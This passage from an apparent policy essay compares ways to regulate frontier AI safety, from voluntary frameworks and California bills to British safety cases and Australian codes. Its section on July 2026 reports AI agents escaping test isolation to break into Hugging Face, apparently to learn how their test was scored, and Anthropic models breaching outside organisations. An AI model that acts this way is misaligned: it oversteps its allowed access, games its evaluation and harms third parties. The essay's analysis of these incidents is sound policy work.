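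These results count against the view that companies always respond to a legal duty with empty paperwork. Planning was compulsory, so a plant could not avoid it by promising nothing, as a company can under a voluntary scheme. Planning may also have shown managers where they were wasting chemicals they had paid for. An AI developer might likewise find that better security protects its own trade secrets. It is much less likely to find that a filter against biological weapons pays for itself, so the pollution laws are a weaker guide to risks that mostly threaten outsiders.

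Coglianese and Nash reviewed several studies of this approach and concluded that it can improve environmental performance, but that the gains are unlikely to be large or reliable enough for it to be society's main form of protection. None of the studies of banks, chemical companies or state laws directly measured whether penalties led companies to make weaker promises. They do suggest that compulsory planning can help, that a voluntary code without sanctions may achieve little, and that a regulator should be wary of a test conducted by the company that stands to lose from a bad result.

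### What AI developers have promised and kept

AI developers' safety frameworks were already vague before California could fine anyone for breaking them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve frameworks. They used 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

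Low marks are not surprising when the comparison is with industries that have managed danger for decades. But a company could score 54 per cent, three times the median, by copying the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion.

Much of the weakness is in the wording. Most of the companies qualified important steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and all twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Some had also weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. The scores measure what a company wrote down, so a careless company with a detailed framework could outscore a careful one with a short framework.

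SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after SaferAI had assessed these texts, so fines under the act cannot have directly caused their vagueness. Legal caution could still have played a part, because companies may have expected regulation and their lawyers already had to consider deception law and private lawsuits. But since the texts were vague even before the act could be enforced, a state would have little reason to expect that postponing enforcement would produce precise promises.

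Whether companies keep unenforced promises is a separate question. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges they had made to the Biden administration. The average score was just over half the maximum, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. But the scores relied on what the companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security in public. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check the promises than that companies broke them.

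### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company with SaferAI's highest score, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its best-known promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

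The company argues that a developer that stops alone does little for safety if less careful rivals carry on, and that it loses its influence over how the technology develops. One reply is that a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close, because a company is then most tempted to continue. A pledge that lapses under competition also gives rivals no assurance that they could safely slow down too.

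The rewrite came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Under the act, California could have fined Anthropic for failing to pause when its framework required it to, and withdrawing the pledge removed that risk. But the maximum fine was too small to explain much of the decision. If keeping the pledge meant a month's delay that cost $500 million, as in the earlier invented example, a $1 million fine for breaking it would be only 0.2 per cent of that sum. An official finding that Anthropic had broken its most famous pledge would probably have hurt it more than the fine, especially with customers and recruits who chose the company for its caution.

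Competition explains the change better. The promise that Anthropic dropped would have put it at the greatest disadvantage against its rivals, and its new condition explicitly mentions them. Before anyone could enforce developers' safety frameworks under California's law, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already found that several developers measured their risks relative to competitors, and had warned that this could lead them all to lower their standards together.

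Both explanations can be partly true, since a company that already doubts a promise has more reason to delete it once a court might enforce it. If developers that SB 53 does not cover also abandon promises to pause, competition is probably the cause. If only covered developers do so, and they mainly delete precise promises that would have been easy to keep, the law is a more likely cause.

The right remedy depends on why developers promise less. If they fear fines, the state can lower the fines, or excuse honest mistakes that a company reports quickly. Neither would restore a promise that a company dropped because its rivals were catching up. To restore it, the state would have to impose the same obligation on the rivals.

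### Whether enforcement should wait

Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments who now works at Anthropic, argues that premature enforcement discourages useful experimentation. Nobody yet knows which thresholds, tests and safeguards will work. A company can find out by adopting an ambitious commitment and publicly revising the parts that prove impractical. If each failed attempt brings a penalty, companies will promise only what they already know how to do, and legislators will have fewer examples to learn from when they write permanent rules.

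This argument is reasonable, although Anthropic benefits from it. It is strongest where even leading companies are unsure what to do. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would score only 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests this may be because the methods are still being developed. If the regulator fined developers for missing an experimental threshold, they could well stop committing to one.

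The argument is much weaker for governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them. A company following the best practices would score 75 per cent on governance, but the median company scored 20 per cent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Companies in other industries have long had auditors and senior risk officers, so an AI developer doesn't need freedom to experiment before appointing them.

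A regulator could therefore enforce the established practices now and let developers label other commitments experimental. Developers would have to publish the results of an experimental commitment, including failures, but would pay no fine for missing it. They would have an incentive to label everything experimental, so the exemption would need to expire after a year or two, and someone other than the developer would have to decide which commitments qualified.

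## Duties whose content the state decides

A legislature that does not want developers to choose how much they promise can write their safety duties into law. It then has to decide how detailed to make those duties, and whether to regulate the developer's methods, the results or the release of the model.

### Four kinds of duty

The examples in the table are invented.

| Duty | AI example | What the regulator has to show |
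|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | Two named employees must approve every copy of a model's weights | Somebody made a copy without both approvals |
| Performance standard | Expert testers given a week must fail to get past the weapons filter in at least 999 of 1,000 attempts | The testers succeeded more than once in 1,000 attempts |
| General duty of reasonable care | The developer must take reasonable care to prevent its models from enabling a catastrophe | A careful developer would have done more |
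| Prohibition on release | No developer may release a model that poses an unacceptable risk of catastrophe | The remaining risk is too high |

The specific rule is the easiest to enforce, because an inspector only has to read the approval log. But even if the developer fully complied, a thief could still take the weights by another route. A performance standard specifies the result and leaves the method to the developer. It works only if somebody can measure the result, which is difficult because a filter that holds for a week may still fail against an attacker who has a year.

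A developer can meet a duty of care and still be prohibited from releasing its model, because the duty concerns how the developer behaves and the prohibition concerns how dangerous the model is. For example, a developer could take every precaution a careful company would take and still end up with a model that helps people make weapons. New York's dropped clause was such a prohibition on release.

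*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". Rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know what conduct it wants. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers follow them, and urgently building the regulator's staff and expertise. Over time, the regulator would probably replace more of the principles with rules.

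That advice is two years old and depends on assumptions that Schuett and colleagues list. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them but do not have the public's interests at heart. They also assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They say that anyone who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules.

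Some of the assumptions fit certain practices better than others. There is no settled method for measuring whether a model could escape control, so a legislature can write little more than a principle on that subject. But a requirement to appoint an internal auditor could be a specific rule from the start.

### How Britain enforces a duty without details

Britain has relied on a broad safety duty since the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Two years earlier, a committee under Lord Robens had reported that the country had too much detailed safety law, and that the volume of it led people to think of safety as a matter for government inspectors. The act requires every employer to ensure the health and safety of its employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and imposes a similar duty towards other people whom the business may endanger. It does not say which precautions satisfy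 either duty.

Four things fill the gap:

1. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, publishes guidance and approved codes of practice. Ignoring a code is not an offence in itself, but an employer that ignored a relevant one and faces prosecution must show that it complied with the law in some other way.
2. An inspector who believes an employer is breaking the law can order it to put things right by a deadline. If an activity involves a risk of serious injury, the inspector can order it to stop immediately.
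3. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The prosecutor has to show that people were exposed to a risk, but not that anyone was hurt. The Court of Appeal confirmed this in 1993, in a case about bacteria in the Science Museum's cooling system.
4. Courts explain the standard as they decide cases. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which interpreted the same phrase in an older law, the Court of Appeal compared the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

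Suppose an AI law used the same test. A developer lets AI agents practise hacking on its own network, and a second layer of isolation would cost $2 million a year. Without it, the agents have a 2 per cent chance each year of breaking out and doing $50 million of damage to other people, an expected loss of $1 million a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not justify the layer, but the developer would have to pay for it because $2 million is not grossly more than $1 million. If the layer cost $20 million a year, the developer could probably refuse. These figures are invented, and the law sets no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

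The test's result is much less certain for catastrophes. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster made a month's delay worth $1 billion to the world. At one in a million, the same delay would be worth $1 million. Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster differ by at least that factor of a thousand, so the regulator and the developer could both calculate honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

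### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, restarted a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The resulting leak caused explosions and a fire that killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that government inspections of the platform had been superficial. It recommended that every operator be required to submit a "safety case" to the regulator, and that safety regulation move to the HSE from the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production.

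Regulations made in 1992 put this into effect. The operator identifies the ways in which a major accident could happen and argues, with evidence, that its equipment, procedures and management control the risks. The HSE examines this safety case and may refuse to accept it, and a platform cannot operate without an accepted one. The operator must then follow the procedures in the case. If it departs from them, it has a defence if following them would have been more dangerous and there was no time to revise the document. A similar defence would help the developer in the earlier example that left out a promised monitoring system but gave access only to laboratories it had checked.

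Under the 1974 act, an inspector usually has to find a problem before acting on it. But an offshore operator has to persuade the regulator before starting work, so an unconvinced regulator does not need to prove that the platform is unsafe. Britain has had no accident on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, though such accidents were rare before then too.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, specialists in safety engineering and law, traces the formal safety case to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and argues that AI researchers have borrowed only part of the method. In established industries, work on the safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Many AI safety cases are written after training and justify a model's release on the grounds that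 tests found nothing wrong. To argue that an aircraft is safe, engineers cite their design decisions as well as its test results. For AI, such decisions might include leaving material out of the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons.

Feakins and colleagues also object to turning the arguments in safety cases into fixed standards, because safety cases are meant to stay flexible. Schuett and colleagues, however, expect regulation to become more rule-based. The two positions are partly compatible, since a regulator could, for example, standardise a test for biological knowledge and still ask each developer to explain why its whole system is safe.

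A safety case can also become "paper safety", engineers' term for a document written to confirm what everyone already believes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In 2009 an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had failed to deal with the hazard that destroyed it. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a developer is safe because it has released many models without a disaster.

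### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have combined several of these duties. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

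Under the bill, courts judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how good its protocol was, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar companies, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. So a developer's protocol would have been evidence for or against it, but following the protocol would not have guaranteed that the developer won the case.

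For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. The Attorney General could also have asked a court to order a developer to stop.

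The bill's opponents made different arguments. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, said the state should regulate harmful uses of AI and not the technology itself. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University warned that developers might stop publishing model weights if the law held them responsible for what other people did with them. OpenAI wanted Congress to handle the issue instead. Anthropic at first objected to penalizing developers before any harm had occurred, but after amendments it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

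Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people would use a system and applied strict standards to even its most basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do.

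A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and exempts low-revenue companies from most of its requirements. Excluding smaller models therefore does not explain why he accepted one bill and not the other. The more important difference is that SB 53 contains no duty to make a model safe. His complaint about basic functions is also weaker than it sounds, since SB 1047 addressed the risk of critical harm and would not have required a developer to justify each ordinary use of a model.

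### Arguments over state-set duties

A developer cannot amend a duty set by the state, and the duty covers dangers that the developer left out of its own framework. It also binds competitors equally. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause partly because rivals might carry on. That reason would be much weaker if the same law obliged rivals to stop, though some might be beyond the law's reach.

The most common objection is that regulators know less about the models than developers do. Safety cases partly answer this, because the developer has to produce the evidence and the official only has to find its weak points. This fits Schuett and colleagues' assumption that regulators are better at judging practices than at writing them. Official testers with access to models can also learn a good deal. But an official who knows little may still accept a persuasive document that leaves out the important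 danger, as the Nimrod safety case did. The objection is therefore a reason to hire experts and give them access. It is a reason to let developers decide for themselves only if regulators would still add nothing with that expertise and access.

Critics also say that AI rules soon become outdated, and some clearly do. A computing threshold that covers only the most capable models in one year may cover ordinary ones a few years later, and may miss a dangerous model that is more efficient. SB 1047 would have let a state board revise its threshold from 2027. A legislature can also put a broad duty in the statute and leave the technical detail to codes that a regulator can change quickly, which is how the main duty in Britain's 1974 act has lasted for more than 50 years. However, an understaffed regulator may not keep the codes current.

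One complaint about broad duties is that a company that cannot tell what is lawful will abandon useful work. Schuett and colleagues answer that the largest developers can handle the uncertainty. This is plausible for companies with large legal departments but not for a university laboratory, which is a good reason to limit the duty to frontier developers and to publish examples of what complies.

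The other complaint is that "reasonable" will come to mean whatever the industry already does. An American court addressed this problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), after two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A judge could apply this reasoning to AI developers that all neglect the same safeguard, though it is harder to know which untried safeguard would contain an AI system than to see that a tug needs a radio.

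### The breaches of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and gained access to its production database, as ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* recounts. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated took part, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also breached outside organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

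These incidents are a hard case for most of the designs because the harm did not depend on a customer using a new model. The table shows how five possible obligations would apply to the breach at Hugging Face.

| Obligation | Would the breach have violated it? | Could a regulator have acted earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow your own registered framework | Only if the developer had promised to contain agents during tests | Only to check such a promise |
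| Run hacking tests on machines with no route to the internet | Yes, as soon as a route existed | Yes, by inspecting the equipment |
| Let no agent under test enter an outside system without permission | Yes, at the first intrusion | Only if the law also required trials of the containment |
| Take reasonable care in training, testing and release | Yes, if a careful developer would have contained the agents better | Yes, if the regulator could inspect tests and stop dangerous ones |
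| Do not release a model that poses an unacceptable risk | No | No |

The specific rule works best here, although Schuett and colleagues would start mainly with principles. Isolating a computer is an old precaution that an inspector can check. The rule would not prevent every mistake, since a company can intend to isolate a machine and configure it wrongly, as Anthropic's experience suggests. It would also be too crude if some useful tests need internet access. But it would have given the developer a clear instruction and let the regulator check the isolation before the agents started work.

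A registered framework could have contained the same instruction. But intrusions of this size fall far below SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, so a developer could comply with the act without mentioning them. SB 1047 had a similar gap. Its duty of care applied before training began, but only to critical harm, and its restriction on using a model exempted reasonable testing. A legislature that wanted to prevent intrusions like these would have to cover testing and set a much lower threshold for harm.

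Nobody could have relied on an official to step in during the attack. OpenAI reported that it identified its agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. If the developer did not know what its agents were doing, an inspector probably would not have known either. The regulator's best chance to intervene was before the test, by examining the containment and monitoring. This supports Feakins and colleagues' argument that a safety case written only for release comes too late.

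### Britain's choice

Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, although the Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release, but companies cooperate voluntarily. AISI's access also depends on other governments. The Trump administration temporarily blocked access for testers outside the United States, and AISI resumed testing only in the autumn, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

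In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie asks the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to set up a regulator to enforce the Seoul commitments. He argues that one regulator could ask a developer to fix a weakness once, while the present approach leaves thousands of businesses to deal with it separately. He compares AISI to a fire alarm in a building without sprinklers or fire exits, because it can warn of danger but cannot make anyone act.

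Ritchie's proposal could lead to either type of regulator. Because the Seoul text leaves the thresholds to the companies, a regulator that enforced it as written would only hold them to their own promises. But Ritchie also wants minimum standards and mandatory testing before release, and would allow the state to block some models. To achieve that, Parliament would have to set the thresholds or let the regulator set them.

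One objection is that companies will tell AISI less if a regulator might use the information against them. Ritchie takes this seriously and proposes keeping AISI and the regulator separate, with strict limits on what they share. He adds that the voluntary system may fail anyway, because a company that learns of a danger from AISI could later face a negligence claim for having ignored it. Another objection is that banning a foreign model would not protect Britain from a pandemic that the model helped to start abroad. He accepts this for the most severe global risks, but replies that Britain can effectively keep out a model that has sexual conversations with children.

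Parliamentary committees have gone further. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a single AI regulator with enforcement powers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, the first being the lack of any definition of acceptable harm. It called for a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and said decisions about acceptable risk "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

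According to SCL, a British association for technology lawyers, the committee's plan would have ministers decide what risks society should accept, AISI supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the limits. The regulator could demand independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, block a release and suspend a service. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company applied its own threshold and judged for itself whether it had met that threshold.

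This is almost purely a substantive safety duty, and it covers testing as well as release. Its weakness is jurisdiction, because the committee notes that most of the firms behind the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, beyond Britain's legal reach. A British regulator could not have inspected a test in California without the company's agreement. It could have threatened to keep the company's products out of Britain, but carrying out the threat would also have harmed British users. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States.

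The government has been more cautious. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The government is instead using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns the security of essential services and their suppliers. It was unclear whether the bill covered AI models. Baroness Kidron proposed an amendment, listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), to find out whether one of the bill's definitions included chatbots. In the Commons, Sobel (2026) had proposed an amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, to create emergency powers for use when an AI system contributed to a serious security failure. The Commons had not considered it by early June.

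On 19 October, the government proposed its own new clause. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause is meant to help establish how AI security incidents occur and prevent them from happening again, and secondary legislation will set out the detail after consultation. Smith reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and punish those that refuse. In *Cyber security*, Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Miller's description is closer to the government's stated purpose, though the regulations could extend the power in practice. Neither describes a limit on how dangerous a model may be.

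On the narrower reading, the clause would help officials investigate breaches like July's but would not require developers to prevent them. Miller adds that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

The Lords had added the clause by the time MPs debated the bill again in late November. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was at a "tipping point", and said he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement called the Manchester compact, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he wants developers to disclose risks, report incidents quickly and let independent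 experts check how they manage the risks. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI. None of these measures creates the regulator that the business committee wants. Ministers normally answer a select committee's report within two months, so their reply is due in January 2027.

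## Registering a framework only if it is adequate

A regulator can let each company write its own framework of safety rules but register the framework only if it is adequate. Breaking a registered rule is then an offence. The regulator could refuse to register a framework that promised "such safeguards as the chief executive considers appropriate" until the company wrote something better. Australia's better-off-overall test for enterprise agreements works similarly, except that workers have already voted for the agreement when the Fair Work Commission examines it.

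### Enforced self-regulation

The criminologist who later proposed tripartism with Ian Ayres gave this design its name. Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, argued that companies are often better than governments at inspecting themselves, but no more willing to act on what they find. At one Australian drug factory he visited, three inspectors from the American parent company usually came unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. He proposed the following arrangement:

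1. The government compels each company to write rules for its own circumstances.
2. Citizens' groups and other interested parties comment on the draft. The agency then approves it or returns it as too weak, and may not approve anything below the minimum that the legislature has set.
3. The company sets up an internal compliance group to enforce the rules.
4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency, and commits a crime by staying silent.
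5. The agency audits the group, makes some spot checks of its own and prosecutes violations, especially at companies that undermine their compliance groups.

Braithwaite's main example was accounting. Many countries require "true and fair" accounts, but a company in court can usually find an eminent accountant to say that its accounts qualify. A single detailed rule for all businesses would suit neither a bank nor a corner shop. A company's own rules can be short and precise because they have to fit only that company. The same reasoning applies to safety frameworks. In the earlier calculation, a developer did best by promising tests "where appropriate", but a regulator that could return the draft would remove that option.

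He listed eleven advantages. Four concern the rules, which would fit the company, change faster, allow better methods and cover more hazards. Three concern the company, which would be more committed to rules it had written, follow one rulebook instead of two, and pay for most of the inspection. The other four concern enforcement. Internal inspectors would catch more offenders, companies would discipline more of them, prosecutors would win more cases because the rules were precise, and managers would find it easier to comply than to fight their own compliance director.

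He also listed nine weaknesses and replied to each.

| Weakness | Braithwaite's reply |
|---|---|
| The agency must approve many more rules | Rules for one company are quicker to check, and savings on enforcement outweigh the cost |
| Business gains more influence over regulation | National minimum standards limit cosy deals, and some limits should not be negotiable at all |
| Companies face delay and paperwork | A reputable company already has rules, and would no longer follow two sets |
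| Courts may not accept privately written law | American courts already punish breaches of it |
| Different rules for different companies weaken the law's moral force | Agencies can insist on common minimums, and more convictions would strengthen the law |
| Companies gain power over their employees | They already discipline staff, and the government would gain a veto over their policies |
| Companies will write in loopholes | No satisfactory answer, but complex general laws have loopholes too |
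| Companies cannot command obedience as a government can | The state would stand behind their rules |
| Nobody can fully guarantee the compliance group's independence | Reporting lines and criminal liability help, though managers can still apply pressure |

The loophole problem seems the most serious for AI. Braithwaite admitted that company lawyers would spend longer on the text than any official, and he relied on the rules being simple, which a frontier developer's framework is not. His evidence also came largely from interviews with more than 200 executives, who had reason to describe their internal controls as tough. He presented the model as an idea that still needed testing.

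Parts of this design already existed in American law. A court upheld penalties against Chrysler for building cars that didn't match the specifications in its own approved application, although the company said the cars still met federal emissions limits. Oil companies had to write plans for preventing spills and faced penalties of $5,000 a day for departing from them. An engineer certified each plan, but the government reviewed it only after a spill. SB 53 resembles that scheme but doesn't require an engineer's certification.

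### Special rules in British coal mines

Britain used a version of this design from 1855, when Parliament set general rules for all coal mines and let owners add special rules for their own. The special rules became law once the Home Secretary approved them. The *Coal Mines Regulation Act, 1887* (Irish Statute Book) contains a later, more detailed version.

Its 39 general rules covered matters such as ventilation, safety lamps and explosives. Some of them left details to each mine's special rules. For example, if the winding machinery had no automatic device to stop a cage from rising too far, Parliament required a cage carrying men to slow to three miles an hour after a point in the shaft that the mine's special rules fixed. An AI law could similarly require outside tests before every release and let each framework specify which tests suit the model.

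The owner, agent or manager of a new mine had to follow these steps:

1. Draft the special rules and send them to the local inspector within three months of starting work.
2. Before sending them, post them at the mine for at least two weeks, with a notice that workers could send objections to the inspector.
3. Wait up to 40 days for the Home Secretary. If he did not object, the rules took effect.
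4. If he thought the rules unreasonable or insufficient for safety, he could propose changes. They took effect unless the owner objected within 20 days.
5. If the owner did object, arbitrators settled the rules. The owner and the inspector could each appoint one, who had to know mining from practice and have no interest in that mine. If the two disagreed, an umpire, such as a county court judge or a magistrate, made the final decision.

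The Home Secretary could therefore reject a weak rule but could not impose a stronger one on an owner willing to go to arbitration. The workers could object to the draft, but they were not a party to the arbitration. A short act of 1896 later provided for them to have representatives there.

Either side could propose changes later through the same procedure, so the state could reopen rules that had become inadequate. Australia's Commission had no way to do this for zombie agreements.

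Everyone at the mine had to obey the special rules as if Parliament had enacted them. Under the text in the Irish Statute Book, a manager could be fined up to £20 for a breach and a worker up to £2, and a wilful breach that endangered people could mean three months in prison. The owner, agent and manager were also guilty of anyone else's breach unless they had taken all reasonable means to enforce the rules. Many defendants were miners. The Northern Mine Research Society describes frequent reports of men in court for a "Breach of the Special Rules", most of whom paid a few shillings and costs. An AI regulator should check whom a framework holds responsible, because a company could write one that makes a junior engineer answerable for a release that executives had rushed.

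By the end of the century, ministers were finding the special rules inadequate. In 1896 the Home Secretary told Parliament it was "very doubtful" whether special rules could legally enforce some precautions that his inspectors considered essential, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. When Parliament rewrote the law in 1911, it gave priority to regulations for all mines. A proposed amendment would have let a referee review any special regulation that the Home Secretary had refused (Hansard, 1911). Charles Masterman, speaking for the government, replied that owners of even quite small mines could then escape the general regulations by forcing a costly arbitration. The amendment failed, although a referee could still settle objections to special regulations that the Home Secretary intended to approve.

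Common rules suited Britain's coal mines because there were thousands of them, with much the same hazards. An AI regulator would have perhaps a dozen frameworks to read, so Masterman's complaint about the burden of arbitration applies less to it. His point that owners could use the procedure to avoid common rules still applies, because a large developer could easily afford an arbitration over every clause.

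### Australia's codes for online services

Australia applied the design to internet companies in 2022. Its eSafety Commissioner, an official who regulates online safety, must give the industry the first chance to write the rules. The process, parts of which eSafety describes in a statement on codes and standards, has four steps:

1. Industry associations draft a code for each section of the industry, such as social media, search engines or app stores.
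2. If the Commissioner is satisfied that a code provides "appropriate community safeguards", she may register it. It then binds every company in that section, including those that took no part in the drafting.
3. Only if she is not satisfied may she write a standard herself. Parliament can strike down her standard, but it does not review the industry's codes.
4. She investigates possible breaches. If a company breaks a code, she can order it to comply, and it faces a penalty if it disobeys. Breaking a standard can bring a penalty without such an order.

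The first eight codes dealt with child sexual abuse material and content promoting terrorism. In June 2023 the Commissioner accepted five, covering social media, internet providers, app stores, hosting and equipment, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects two sectors' commitments to reduce illegal and harmful content*. She refused a code for "relevant electronic services", which include email, messaging, online games and dating sites, and another for "designated internet services", a broad group of websites, apps and file storage. She objected mainly because services such as email and online storage had not promised to look for known images of child abuse.

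She also delayed her decision on the code for search engines. Microsoft and Google had announced they would add generative AI to theirs, and the draft did not deal with the new risks. eSafety's *Search engine code gets green light with new AI protections* reports that she told the industry to start again and accepted the version that covered generative AI. She registered it in September.

She replaced the two refused codes with her own standards. eSafety's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* shows that she registered them on 21 June 2024 and that they took effect on 22 December. The standards apply to some services that run or distribute generative AI models. According to eSafety's *Industry standards to tackle worst of the worst online content a key step closer*, they include requirements for services without controls against generating material such as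 synthetic child abuse images. Some apps that make pornography or "nudify" photographs may fall into this group.

A second set of nine codes aimed to keep pornography and other unsuitable material from children. In June 2025 the Commissioner accepted three and asked for stronger commitments in the other six, which she registered that September. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* says they cover generative AI services and companion chatbots. This time she obtained all nine codes without writing a standard.

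These codes bind whole sections of the industry, so an individual company cannot write its own rules, as Braithwaite wanted companies to do. Members' commercial interests also differ, so an industry association may offer only what its most reluctant members will accept. Still, the search code shows that by refusing to register a code, a regulator can make an industry address a risk it left out.

### Australia's move to a duty of care

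On 25 November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a law that, according to Goel's *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), will replace the codes, the standards and a separate set of government expectations with a single duty of care. Online services, including AI chatbots, must take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm (Biometric Update, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*, 2026). The maximum fine is 5 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or A$109 million, whichever is greater.

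The duty will probably apply from December 2027. The law was still awaiting royal assent when Diario Popular's *Australia aprobó una ley que multará a las plataformas digitales* (2026) described it, and companies will have 12 months after assent to prepare. They must write a risk assessment at least once a year and before major changes to their services. According to the article, eSafety's guidance will be central in deciding which measures are enough, so the regulator will now write much of the detail that industry associations used to write.

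Users will also be able to sue a company for breaching its duty. The governing Labor Party added this right to win the Greens' votes in the Senate, as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports. The right gives people outside the regulator some of the power that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for public-interest groups, although suing does not give a user access to the regulator's evidence.

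DIGI, which represents internet companies, says the law is too vague for businesses to know how to comply. Codes were somewhat less vague, and companies may come to miss them. The government preferred to make companies responsible for harm in general, because a code protects people only from the dangers its drafters thought to include. The search code nearly left out generative AI for that reason. But the new duty concerns people who use online services and does not give Australia a regulator for catastrophic risks from frontier models.

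### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act first sets a duty, then lets companies write much of the detail. It applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Huijts lists the main duties as evaluating the model, testing it against attack, reducing its risks, reporting incidents and keeping it secure. These duties cover a wider set of harms than the American state laws. CSIS mentions disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights and damage to the environment, all of which count even if they cause fewer than 50 deaths.

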